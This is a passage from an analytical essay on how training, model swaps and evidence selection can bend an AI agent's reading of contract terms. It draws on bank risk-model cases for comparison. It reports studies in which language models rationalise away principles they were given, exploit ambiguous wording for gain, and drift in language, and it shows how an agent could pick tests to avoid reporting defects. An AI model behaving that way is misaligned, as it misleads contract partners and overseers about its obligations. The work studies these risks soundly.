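A can also keep a single model and control what evidence reaches it. At first sight, this shouldn't help an agent that reasons correctly. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, the beliefs a test might produce must average out to the belief held before it. If A expected a test to lower its belief in a defect, it should already have lowered that belief.

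Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a person can gain by choosing which test to run, even if they report every result honestly and their audience knows how the test was designed. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability reaches 0.5. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30 percent of the time. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. An incriminating result then raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts 60 percent of the time.

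The leasing company can do the reverse. Suppose it must report a compressor whenever its agent's belief in a defect is at least 0.5, and the belief currently stands at 0.6. A now orders one more test. The test never raises a false alarm, but it detects only 36 percent of real defects. A positive result proves the defect and raises the belief to 1. A negative result lowers it to 0.49, because 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 of the total probability belongs to missed defects and 0.4 to sound machines, and 0.384 / 0.784 is about 0.49. Writing p for the chance of a negative result,

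0.49p + 1·(1 − p) = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.78.

The test therefore frees A from its duty to report about 78 percent of the time, while the average belief stays at 0.6. A would have had to report every time without the test, and would have been free only 40 percent of the time with a perfect one. With this test, 64 percent of real defects go unreported. An engineer could still defend it easily, since having no false alarms sounds like a virtue.

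This gain depends on the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't gain this way if the receiver's response is proportional to the belief. If A had to pay 60 percent of the cost of an inspection at a belief of 0.6, and 49 percent at 0.49, its average payment would be the same whichever test it ran. The threshold also gives A a reason to avoid testing when its belief starts at 0.4, because it owes nothing at that point and a new test can only create a duty.

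The gain has a firm limit. A correct reasoner with a starting belief of 0.6 has at most an 80 percent chance of ending below 0.5, however many tests A runs and even if A stops as soon as the results suit it. With a starting belief of 0.95, the chance is at most 10 percent. Selecting evidence is therefore most useful in borderline cases.

This ceiling protects the plant only if the agent accounts for how A gathered its evidence, which an ordinary training run may not do. Suppose technicians visit only the compressors that the agent reports. Their records will then include every false alarm but few of the faults that the agent missed. A model trained on those records without correcting for this selection will learn to report less often, and only the data will limit how far its average belief can drift.

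### Learning that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice, and who would find a banker's rewards easier to obtain. The child can ask either parent and treats the first answer as final.

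Their definitions compare what the agent learns with what it does. Let ρ be the learning process, h the history of the agent's actions and observations, and R a possible reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over all environments and ξ is the agent's prior belief about them. In words, the facts settle the goal and the agent's actions only help to discover it. The process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is riggable.

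If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the learning is unriggable but influenceable, because the choice of parent may change the answer but the child can't predict how. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

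These definitions apply to contracts if we replace the reward function with the reading of a term. A company that retrains once, with random settings and without checking what it would owe, is like the child who can't predict the answers. If it instead trains ten models and compares what it would owe under each, it is like the child who knows the answers in advance. Its reading is then riggable, because it can expect to owe less by training more models.

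In the compressor test, A's belief about whether the machine has a defect is uninfluenceable, because the defect is a matter of fact. But A still lowers the chance that A must report from 100 to about 22 percent by choosing a particular test. When a duty depends on whether a belief crosses a threshold, A can rig the duty even if A learns honestly.

The consequences for the agent carry over less well. In the work of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent's goal changes. The agent may accept a loss that is certain under every goal it is considering to end up with an easier goal, or refuse to ask a question when it already knows it won't like the answer. A has a fixed goal, profit, and rigs only its obligations, so it has no reason to accept a certain loss. It does have the same motive to avoid asking questions.

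Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to remove the agent's influence. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope in the next hour, it has an incentive to write the goal itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering. A contract could similarly refer to what "material anomaly" would have meant without the update. However, they acknowledge that someone must still define the words in the instruction, such as "asking" and "parent". They also expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. The agent's reading of the contract is such a process, because A has the right to retrain the agent.

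### Limits on the gain

Requiring accuracy limits how much models can differ. Marx and colleagues prove that if the best model is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and a competitor in at most e + ε, the two can disagree on at most 2e + ε of them. With only two possible answers, the models disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. If the best model errs in 5 percent of cases and A may lose 1 percentage point of accuracy, at most 11 percent of A's classifications can change.

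The bound is weaker than it sounds because reports are rare. If the agent classifies 1,000 sensor readings a month and reports thirty, the bound allows 110 changes, more than enough to eliminate every report. Dropping eighteen reports changes only 1.8 percent of the classifications. If nine of them were false alarms and nine were real faults, overall accuracy stays the same. Accuracy constrains A much more if the parties measure it on the cases where a duty is at stake.

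Sometimes there are few alternatives to choose from. In Singh and Castillo's study, two randomly chosen models agreed on 91 percent of predictions, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70 percent of prisoners. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the requirements they placed on the models left less room for disagreement than accuracy alone would have. For example, no model could raise a prisoner's score for making progress in rehabilitation. A contract could similarly require that a stronger vibration never make a report less likely. However, Singh and Castillo weren't searching for models that disagreed, whereas A would be.

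Telling an agent to search for a favorable result can also have little effect on its estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to pick the defensible analysis whose result was closest to a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7 to 26 percent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for the other, but both rises could be due to chance. The first agent's overall verdict still flipped, partly because it relaxed its standard for what counted as support. A contract that controls only the estimates would therefore leave A free to shift the verdict.

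Training costs limit the number of candidates, though perhaps not by much. If the amount A owes over the life of the contract has a standard deviation of $4,000 across candidates, choosing among ten candidates saves A about $6,200, and adding ten more saves only another $1,300. The second ten are worth training only if each costs less than about $130. Training a large model from scratch costs far more than that, but A can reword a prompt for almost nothing.

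Finally, A chooses a model using past cases, but its actual saving depends on future ones. A model may have produced few reports last year partly because last year's faults happened to suit it. If half of the variance among the candidates' totals comes from this kind of luck, A can expect to keep only half of the apparent saving.

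## When training bends an agent's reading without a plan to do so

An agent's reading of the agreed terms can shift in the company's favour even when nobody has deliberately compared candidate models by what the company would owe under each.

Suppose the leasing company's engineers retrain its agent by rewarding it for low repair bills. They don't consider the monitoring contract, which isn't in the training data. The agent learns to ignore minor vibrations. When it goes back to work, it can again read the contract, which includes a promise to report every "material anomaly". It could follow the contract and give up the behaviour that training rewarded, break the contract openly, or conclude that minor vibrations were never material, in which case it would see no conflict between ignoring them and keeping the promise.

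In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, a reasoner starts from a preferred conclusion, plays up the reasons for it and plays down the reasons against it. Researchers can look for this in a language model by training it towards one behaviour and then giving it written rules that require the opposite.

### Howe and Carroll's experiment

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The other four used two sets of questions, one about choosing a safe or a risky option and one about taking a reward now or a larger one later. For each set, they trained one copy of the model towards each answer. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and they used the best and worst as examples of what to do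 and what to avoid. The scores depended only on the answer and its format, so training did not directly reward any particular way of reasoning.

They then gave the model new questions with a list of principles that required the opposite of what it had learned. A model trained to recommend safe options, for instance, had to answer under principles that favoured risk. They ran the test on versions of the model from successive rounds. In terms of r(w, s; M), they held the text w and the situations s constant and varied the model M.

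In all five settings, the models followed the principles less as training went on, and they increasingly misread or played down the principles to justify this. One set of principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but a model recommended the immediate reward and justified this by writing, "I may not even need it in a year". Another model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

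The questions about risk are the most informative. Each model's excuses justified the kind of option it had been trained towards, whether safe or risky. A general preference for caution could explain the excuses of the model trained towards safe options, but not those of the model trained towards risky ones.

Howe and Carroll measured the trend by having a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them rated 50 responses by hand, and the two ratings matched exactly in 27 and came within one point in 46. But all 50 responses came from a single round of one setting, so they are little evidence that the model's ratings would match a human's in the other four. The ratings may also partly reflect the disobedience itself, since when a model discusses its principles and then ignores them, its reasoning will nearly always look motivated.

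The model's compliance also depended on how the prompt was worded. Outside the harmful-request setting, the prompt asked the model for the response it believed correct before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged it to commit to an answer early. The model complied more often under a stricter prompt that just told it to follow the principles, but in most settings compliance still fell during training. Each experiment ran once, on about sixty test questions per setting.

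Some evidence suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to Llama 3. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested models from several families on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint favouring one option. The models often moved to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could predict this before the model had written any reasoning, as well as a language model could after reading the full reasoning. So the pull towards the answer seems to be present before the model writes its reasons. But the pull came from the question, and the researchers didn't retrain the models.

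Howe and Carroll's result leaves much unknown about the chemical plant. Their principles were instructions, not a bargain on which another party had relied, and nobody trained the model to gain from a contract. The model was also far weaker than current ones, and greater ability might help an agent resist the effect or find better excuses. Every training example conflicted with the later principles. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading laboratory would train a model this way, and ask whether the effect would survive if only 5 percent of the examples were bad. Rewarding low repair bills would conflict with the contract mainly in borderline cases, though those are the ones where the meaning of "material" matters.

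Howe and Carroll also separate motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasons differ from the process that produced its answer. A model's written reasons can match its actual reasoning even when that reasoning is biased. The leasing company's agent could therefore give the plant a sincere explanation of why it stopped reporting vibrations. Such explanations can also persuade a small monitoring model.

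### Replacing one model with another

The company might switch to another supplier's model instead of retraining its agent. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) tested how much this could matter by collecting 158,388 decisions from five leading AI systems. The decisions concerned a party that had received a better offer and could break its contract while fully compensating its partner. Some legal theorists hold that such a party may either perform or pay, while others regard a contract as a promise that one ought to keep.

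Given the same facts, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 3.9 percent of the time and GPT-5 recommended it 100 percent of the time. Rizner, in a summary also titled *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, adds that every model correctly calculated that a breach became profitable at about $2,001. The models therefore differed in whether they recommended acting on that calculation, perhaps because they had learned different norms about promises.

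Some contracts fix in advance what a party must pay for breaking them. Including such a clause raised recommendations to breach by 8.9 percentage points on average, and by 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier experiments found the same tendency in people, who seem to treat a stated price as permission. A plant that insisted on a damages clause to protect itself might therefore make the leasing company's agent more willing to break the contract.

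The same prompt can have a different effect after a switch to another model. Rizner reports that telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised recommendations to breach by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1 but lowered them by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of this is evidence of self-interest. The models were advising an imaginary client and gained nothing from either answer, and a switch from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.1 would have made the leasing company's agent more dutiful. Their answers also did not differ over what a term meant. But replacing a model can change what an agent treats as its side's obligation. A duty to send a technician under one model may become, under another, a duty to either send one or pay for the consequences.

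### Words that drift under reward

Training on reward can change how agents use language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), agents negotiated in English over how to divide books, hats and balls. They first learned by imitating 5,808 human conversations and then practised against another agent for points. When both agents learned from this practice, their language diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one agent fixed and gave the other a round of imitation after every four rounds of reward-based learning.

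Their game also gave the agents a reason to agree on the outcome. At the end, each agent separately stated the deal it thought they had made, and both scored zero if the statements conflicted. The monitoring contract has no such rule, and the leasing company can profit when its agent and the plant's agent understand the deal differently.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the drift more exactly. One agent translated French sentences into English, and a second translated the English into German. The researchers rewarded the first agent only for the quality of the final German. Scores for overlap with human translations rose from 16.3 to 24.5 for the German but fell from 27.2 to 12.4 for the English. The agents had found a code that worked well between them but was no longer good English.

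Also rewarding the agent for fluent English brought its English score back up to 21.6. But a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In Lee and colleagues' example, an agent rewarded for fluency could describe two elephants and a lion with a sentence about democracy, if its partner had learned to decode it. When they also rewarded the agent for English that matched a picture of the scene it was describing, the score rose to 23.7.

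Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, reduced language drift without using pictures. They repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original agent learn by imitating the copy. This also improved performance on the task.

In the translation game, the second agent adapted to the first, so the changed language still worked for both. The plant's agent cannot adapt this way when the leasing company retrains its own model in private.

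More recent work suggests that newer training methods leave room for the same problem. Developers now often train models to reason by rewarding only a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show why this leaves the wording of the reasoning free to change. If x is the question, z the written reasoning and y the correct answer, the model's chance of success is

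π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. Training raises the left-hand side. The model can change z in any way that still leads to y without losing reward, so its language can move arbitrarily far from human usage. Imitating a fixed set of examples puts a limit on this drift. Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, though the proof doesn't say by how much.

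The theorem proves only that drift can happen. To test whether it does, the researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, cut off the written solutions at various points, and had other models guess the final answer from the visible part. For Llama and Gemma, solutions were harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. In one solution, a Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. The third model, Qwen, showed almost no drift. It could already solve about 61 percent of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn to solve them. The researchers conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new.

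They also trained five copies of each model on the same data with different random settings. The reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma had more trouble following each other's solutions than the imitation-trained copies did, which suggests that the reward-trained copies had diverged from one another. So even if the leasing company and the plant began with the same model, separate training could lead their agents to use terms differently. But the experiment measured how easily other models could follow a solution, and a solution could become harder to follow without any word changing its meaning.

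Stable wording is also weak evidence that an agent's behaviour hasn't changed. *SCARCE* (2026) studied coding agents that negotiate with each other over many rounds, and found that their behaviour drifted visibly while the phrasing of their private reasoning barely changed.

### Agents that exploit ambiguous terms

An agent choosing between two available readings of a term can favour the one that benefits it, whereas drift in its vocabulary has no built-in tendency to do so. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their objects as possible while complying with requests, then had a user ask for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

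This could still be a fixed habit of handing over as little as possible. The model was no more generous when it had 10,000 objects than when it had ten, and their price made no difference. A second experiment controlled for such a habit with a card game, in which a rule applied to a card that "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'". The conditions can be grouped in two ways, and a heart-shaped black card with an H satisfies the rule under only one of them. For every game in which one reading paid more, the researchers included another in which the other reading did. On their scale from 0 to 100, a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would score 50, and one that always chose the profitable reading would score 100.

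Larger and commercial models tended to score above 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the commercial ones, though its overall score was still far below 100. In one game, it first concluded that its card earned 10 points, then recalled that it had to get the maximum, looked for another valid reading, and claimed 90. A similar test with tax rules is harder to interpret, because many models believed that the government would prefer people to pay less tax. These models had received their goal in a prompt, whereas Howe and Carroll's had acquired a tendency through training. No experiment has yet trained an agent by rewarding it for profit and then measured how it reads an earlier bargain.

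The experiments in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) come closer to real contracts but don't fill this gap. Pairs of agents tried to cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. In some games, a program enforced the contract they had negotiated. In others, a judge model reread their conversation at every turn to decide what the contract covered. On boards where neither agent could reach the goal without the other's chips, both reached it in 79 percent of games with the program, 46 percent with the judge and 61 percent with no contract.

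Wyse and colleagues found no sign that agents had exploited vague terms. Contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as the other kind, but agents with these contracts proposed fewer further trades, apparently because they thought the contract was enough. If the plant loses money under a vague term, it may just have relied on the term too heavily.

Evidence on motive is also mixed in the supply contracts that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues tested. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, 93.6 percent of customers' breaches appeared deliberate, compared with 55.6 percent of suppliers'. Breaches remained about as common when the researchers raised the chance that a party could comply from 55 to 95 percent, although this change should have reduced the other breaches if they were honest failures. The agents had little vague language to reinterpret, because they had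 to state prices, quantities and payments explicitly.

### Accident or pull

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that training pulls an agent towards readings that benefit it. Retrained models make many kinds of error. Some errors will happen to save the leasing company money, and those are the ones the plant will complain about. The differences between Rizner and Krzus's models fit this view, as does the fact that Sullivan and Koller's copies each drifted in a different direction.

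The reversals in the other two experiments are harder to explain by chance. In the card game, the models tended to choose the reading that paid more. In Howe and Carroll's work, the models' excuses supported the behaviour that training had rewarded, though nobody profited from it. If the same holds for contracts, a leasing company that rewards its agent for catching every fault may get an agent that reads "material" too broadly, and so pay for visits it doesn't owe. A company that rewards low repair bills will more likely get a narrow reading. Since companies usually train agents towards something connected with profit, the readings will probably favour them more often than not, though nobody has measured how often.

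Chance errors can also add up to a one-sided change if the company treats them unequally. If an update doubles the number of technicians' visits, engineers will soon look for a fault and may well restore the old model, but they may see an update that halves the visits as progress. The change is then self-serving in effect, even if no one intended it, because whether an error survives depends partly on whether it benefits the company.

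The bias can grow quickly. Suppose each update changes the monthly number of reports by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation σ of four. If the company keeps every update that lowers the number and reverses every one that raises it, the expected change per update is

−σ / √(2π) ≈ −0.4σ

or about 1.6 fewer reports. If it reverses only half of the unfavourable updates, the expected fall is 0.8. With complete filtering, eleven updates would be enough to bring thirty reports a month down to about twelve.

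## Evidence from banks that revise their own risk models

Nobody has recorded which updates companies keep and which they reverse when they retrain AI agents. The closest available measurements come from banks, where investigators and economists have recorded something similar.

As Colliard's theory assumes, many large banks use their own risk models to calculate the capital they must hold. They also use such models to limit how much their traders may buy. In the notation used for the compressors, a rule such as "keep measured risk below $95 million" is the term w, the bank's portfolio is the situation s, and the risk model is M. The bank can replace M without changing the rule's wording, usually with permission from a supervisor or its own risk department. Outsiders can also check the model against later losses.

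### JPMorgan's risk limit

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was building a huge position in credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the episode from nearly 90,000 documents and over 200 recorded calls and message exchanges.

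JPMorgan limited value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, to $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank. It calculated this estimate by averaging the 33 worst of the previous 264 trading days. On 16 January, the office's purchases pushed both figures over their limits. The bank-wide breach lasted four days and ended only when the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million.

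Meanwhile, the office's staff pressed for approval of a new risk model. The office's chief risk officer told a superior that two remedies were under way, offsetting some positions and changing the model, and that changing the model was the more important. The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for 27 January. For the same portfolio on that day, the office's value-at-risk was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

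The limit stayed at $95 million. Staff had discussed lowering it to $70 million, but even that would have allowed more risk than before. On its first day, the new model produced half the old one's figure, so a $70 million limit would have been equivalent to $140 million under the old model, and the unchanged limit was equivalent to $190 million. The traders used the extra allowance, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. The office never breached its limit again. On 6 April the new model showed $68 million, while the old one would have shown $192 million. In May, with the losses public, JPMorgan withdrew the new model and restored the old one.

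JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that it had planned the change for more than a year, partly to comply with new international capital rules, and that the old model overstated risk. Losses should have exceeded the old model's estimate on about 5 days in every 100, but according to Patrick Hagan, who designed the new model, they had never done so in the previous year. If each of 250 trading days had an independent 5 percent chance of such a loss, a year without one would occur about three times in a million. Bad days tend to cluster, so the real chance was higher, but the old model was probably too cautious for that year's trading. Hagan had written that the new method should give higher figures, and was surprised to learn later that it had halved them.

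Hagan's account of the assignment is less favorable to the bank. The assignment began with two related models, and Hagan said the stated aim was to lower the office's risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital. Hagan developed the new value-at-risk model from one of these in about two months, and said he was under "a lot of pressure" from Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the trading. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo had sent the head of the office a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion by changing models.

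Part of the fall in measured risk came from a mistake. Hagan entered data into spreadsheets by hand every day, and the bank later found a calculation error that had probably halved the volatility in the model. JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but this time its reviewers didn't compare the results. They found several problems and asked for plans to fix them, but let the model go into use before anyone had carried out the plans. The error went unnoticed for months. If it had doubled the office's measured risk instead, it would have deepened the breach, and the traders would have called about it within the hour. This is the uneven treatment of mistakes described in the previous section.

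A sincere belief that the old model was too strict can explain why the office wanted a new one, but not the rush in January or the failure to lower the limit. Under the definition used here, an update is self-serving if the gain was even part of the reason for it, so the change qualifies even if everyone involved believed in it.

### Prices within a permitted range

The same office also changed its interpretations without replacing any model. Traders had to record a value, called a mark, for each derivative they held. Dealers quote one price for buying and a higher one for selling, and the office had usually marked its positions near the midpoint. Bank policy allowed some deviation from that midpoint.

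JPMorgan's controller later examined 18 of the positions. At the end of January, the marks were generally close to the midpoint. A month later, five had moved noticeably away from it. By the end of March, 15 were exactly at the edge of the range that favoured the office, one was close to that edge and one was beyond it. The Subcommittee writes that all 18 had moved to the extremes, but its table shows the remaining one still at the midpoint. The office reported losses of $719 million for the quarter, and using midpoint prices would have added $512 million to them.

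The controller accepted the marks as consistent with industry practice because nearly all of them were inside the permitted range, and the bank's outside auditor agreed. The traders said they had estimated the values in good faith. Martin-Artajo said the marks had moved because the office was trading heavily at those prices. But the Subcommittee found trades at the end of March in eight of the positions, and in all eight the trade price was noticeably closer to the midpoint than the mark was. In July, the bank restated its results and moved $660 million of losses into the first quarter.

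Each mark was defensible by itself, or almost, but the pattern is much harder to defend. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the midpoint, all 17 would favour the office less than once in 100,000 tries. The leasing company's agent has a similar range whenever it decides whether a doubtful vibration is "material", and it could drift to one edge of that range without being retrained, so the plant would have no retraining to ask about.

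### Two estimates for one borrower

JPMorgan is a single case, and people investigated it because it ended in disaster. Economists have looked for the same tendency in ordinary lending, where a bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany after 2007, when new rules let banks use their own risk estimates to set their capital requirements. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to do so. Supervisors had to approve each model first and did so gradually, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and others whose requirements did not. The bank produced estimates for both groups of loans.

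This allowed an unusually clean comparison between banks lending to the same firm. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks. Both estimate the chance that it will default, but only one bank's estimate affects how much capital that bank must hold. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than estimates that didn't. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The gap between estimates remained when Behn and colleagues controlled for differences between banks in each year.

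The low estimates were also wrong. They averaged 1.8 percent, while between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of the borrowers defaulted each year. An earlier version of the study, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2016), put the underprediction at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital for these loans if actual default rates had been used instead of the estimates. Estimates that had no effect on capital roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

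The approved models were better at separating borrowers who would default from those who would not, and supervisors had held back the weaker models, so poor model quality is an unlikely explanation for the low estimates. The banks also charged more interest on the loans with the low estimates, 8.8 percent on average compared with 7.9 percent, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. In effect, the banks gave the regulator a more optimistic assessment of borrowers than the one they used to set interest rates.

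Default estimates were most understated for safe borrowers, where the formula that turns estimates into capital requirements is steepest and a small reduction saves the most capital. For the same firm, banks with thin capital gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks, and banks whose business was mainly loans gave lower estimates than other banks. Colliard's theory predicts roughly this pattern if banks choose their estimates strategically, but not if they make honest errors. The gap between capital and actual losses was also worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

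However, Behn and colleagues did not find that banks lowered an estimate once it began to count. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new system. The problem was mostly in new loans. By 2010, estimates were too low by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues think the models performed worse because banks now had a reason to want low numbers, and they say their paper is not about outright fraud. For the compressors, the equivalent would be an agent that keeps reporting faults in the old machines as before but is lenient about every machine installed after the contract began. That would hurt the plant, but it isn't an update to terms already agreed.

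### What banks do when they revise a model

Two other studies look at the revisions themselves. In European stress tests, supervisors describe a hypothetical recession and each bank uses its own models to project its losses. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. They estimated what each bank's 2014 models would have projected for the 2016 recession, allowing for changes in the riskiness of its loans. They treated the difference between that estimate and the bank's actual 2016 projection as the effect of changes to the models. This amounts to holding w and s fixed and measuring the effect of moving from M to M′.

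The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under their old models were the ones whose model changes reduced losses most. *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, a summary for general readers by Niepmann and Stebunovs, describes this as manipulation of the results by some banks. This is the closest any of the studies comes to showing self-serving updates across many firms, but it depends on reconstructing the old models from outside the banks. Errors in the reconstruction could produce some of the same pattern. If a bank's reconstructed model was more pessimistic than its real old model, the bank would seem both to have faced a larger rise in losses and to have reduced them more by changing models.

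Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, collected the revisions to trading-risk models that 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe reported between 2002 and 2019. This is the type of model JPMorgan changed. Of 252 revisions, 146 lowered the capital a bank needed, and only three of the banks tightened their models more often than they loosened them. Where the banks disclosed amounts, loosening a model reduced required capital by over $125 million on average, while tightening one raised it by just over $50 million.

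Regulators try to discourage optimistic models by counting the days on which a bank's loss exceeds its own estimate. A bank with more than four such days in a year has to hold up to a third more capital and may have to revise its model. Sizova estimates that the extra capital averaged at least $11 million a quarter, which is small compared with the savings from a more optimistic model.

Sizova found that each additional day of this kind in the previous year made a bank about 4 percentage points less likely to report a switch to a stricter model, and about 10 points less likely to report any revision. If the penalty worked, a bank with many of these days should be more likely to adopt a stricter model. A company that learns its model is too lenient but leaves it unchanged has no update to disclose. The plant could therefore lose because the leasing company didn't retrain its model when it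 should have.

The estimate warrants some caution. A bank's bad days and its decisions about models may have common causes, so Sizova used only the variation in bad days that came from stock market volatility combined with the legal powers of each country's supervisor. This works only if that combination affects model revisions through bad days alone, but strong supervisors might well press banks to revise their models in turbulent markets for other reasons.

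Sizova's data also contain good evidence in the banks' favor. Their models were meant to produce about 0.63 bad days a quarter but produced 0.38, so on average they overstated risk, as JPMorgan's old model apparently did. Honest corrections to such models would usually lower the risk figures, so a majority of downward revisions doesn't prove opportunism. After revisions, bad days occurred on average at about 0.7 times the usual rate.

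The averages don't show that the models understated risk most when regulators most needed accurate estimates. From 2007 to 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis, the banks had about 1.1 bad days a quarter, well above the target. Among banks already under the capital penalty, a revision was associated with about four times as many bad days. Some of this may reflect violent markets, which produce both penalties and further losses.

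### Rules that leave less to the model

International regulators have since tried to restrict banks' freedom through Basel III, which still allows internal models but limits the choices banks can make in them and how far a model can reduce required capital. Sizova points out that the same reforms halve the extra capital charge that penalizes banks for bad days.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, review the evidence and conclude that large banks often used their discretion over models to hold less capital. They find that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits this discretion. They also favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which requires a minimum of capital for a bank's total assets regardless of the risk the bank's model assigns to them, so retraining the model doesn't change the requirement. The plant could get similar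 protection from a clause that requires ten technician visits a month whatever the agent reports.

Such a rule ignores real differences in risk, which regulators had turned to models to capture. Ten visits a month would likewise be more than needed in a good month and too few in a bad one. In Colliard's theory, a minimum ratio can also push riskier banks towards more optimistic models.

### How far the comparison goes

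The bank studies cover the change in how a party reads the terms, but they don't measure how much a company can take from a partner that has made an investment it can't recover. Unlike the plant, a bank's regulator hasn't dismissed an inspection crew because it relied on the bank, and the bank doesn't profit by trapping the regulator in the relationship.

The regulator also has powers that the plant lacks. It can inspect a model, refuse approval or demand more capital. Banks managed to understate their risk anyway, which suggests that the plant would do worse. But the plant has more reason to watch. A regulator doesn't pay for a bank's losses, and Behn and colleagues note that national regulators also care about the competitiveness of their own banks. JPMorgan sent its main regulator copies of emails about the new model in January 2012, and the regulator asked no questions. A plant manager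 whose compressor broke down without warning would probably ask why.

Hardly anyone within JPMorgan had a separate interest in holding the traders to the limit. The risk officers worked for the same bank as the traders, and the office's most senior risk officer until January told the Subcommittee that enforcing the limits wasn't part of the job.

The marks did have real counterparties. Morgan Stanley and other firms had traded derivatives with the office, and both sides of each trade had to post collateral based on its current value. These firms made their own valuations and disputed JPMorgan's, with disputes peaking at $690 million in mid-April. Morgan Stanley pointed out that JPMorgan's own investment bank valued similar positions much as Morgan Stanley did. After JPMorgan required the office to use midpoint prices, the disputes had almost disappeared by the end of May. No counterparty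 challenged the new risk model in this way, and it stayed in use until the losses discredited it. The situation of a plant that keeps no model of its own is closer to the case of the risk model.

People chose the banks' models, and at JPMorgan they explained why in emails. An AI agent's interpretation of the agreed terms may shift during training without anyone asking for it, which would leave no such record. The German results suggest that this difference matters less than it first appears to, because the bias showed up across many banks without any visible cut to existing estimates.

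The difference in what can be measured may matter more. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so Behn and colleagues could count defaults and say how far the estimates fell short. When the leasing company's agent declines to call a vibration material, there is no comparable outcome to count. The vibration may lead to a breakdown, though most vibrations don't, and either way the parties can still disagree about whether the agent should have reported it.

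Banks also revise their models slowly, whereas the leasing company could change its agent's prompt every day. Sizova's 252 revisions average roughly one per bank per year, and each was a substantial project that needed approval.

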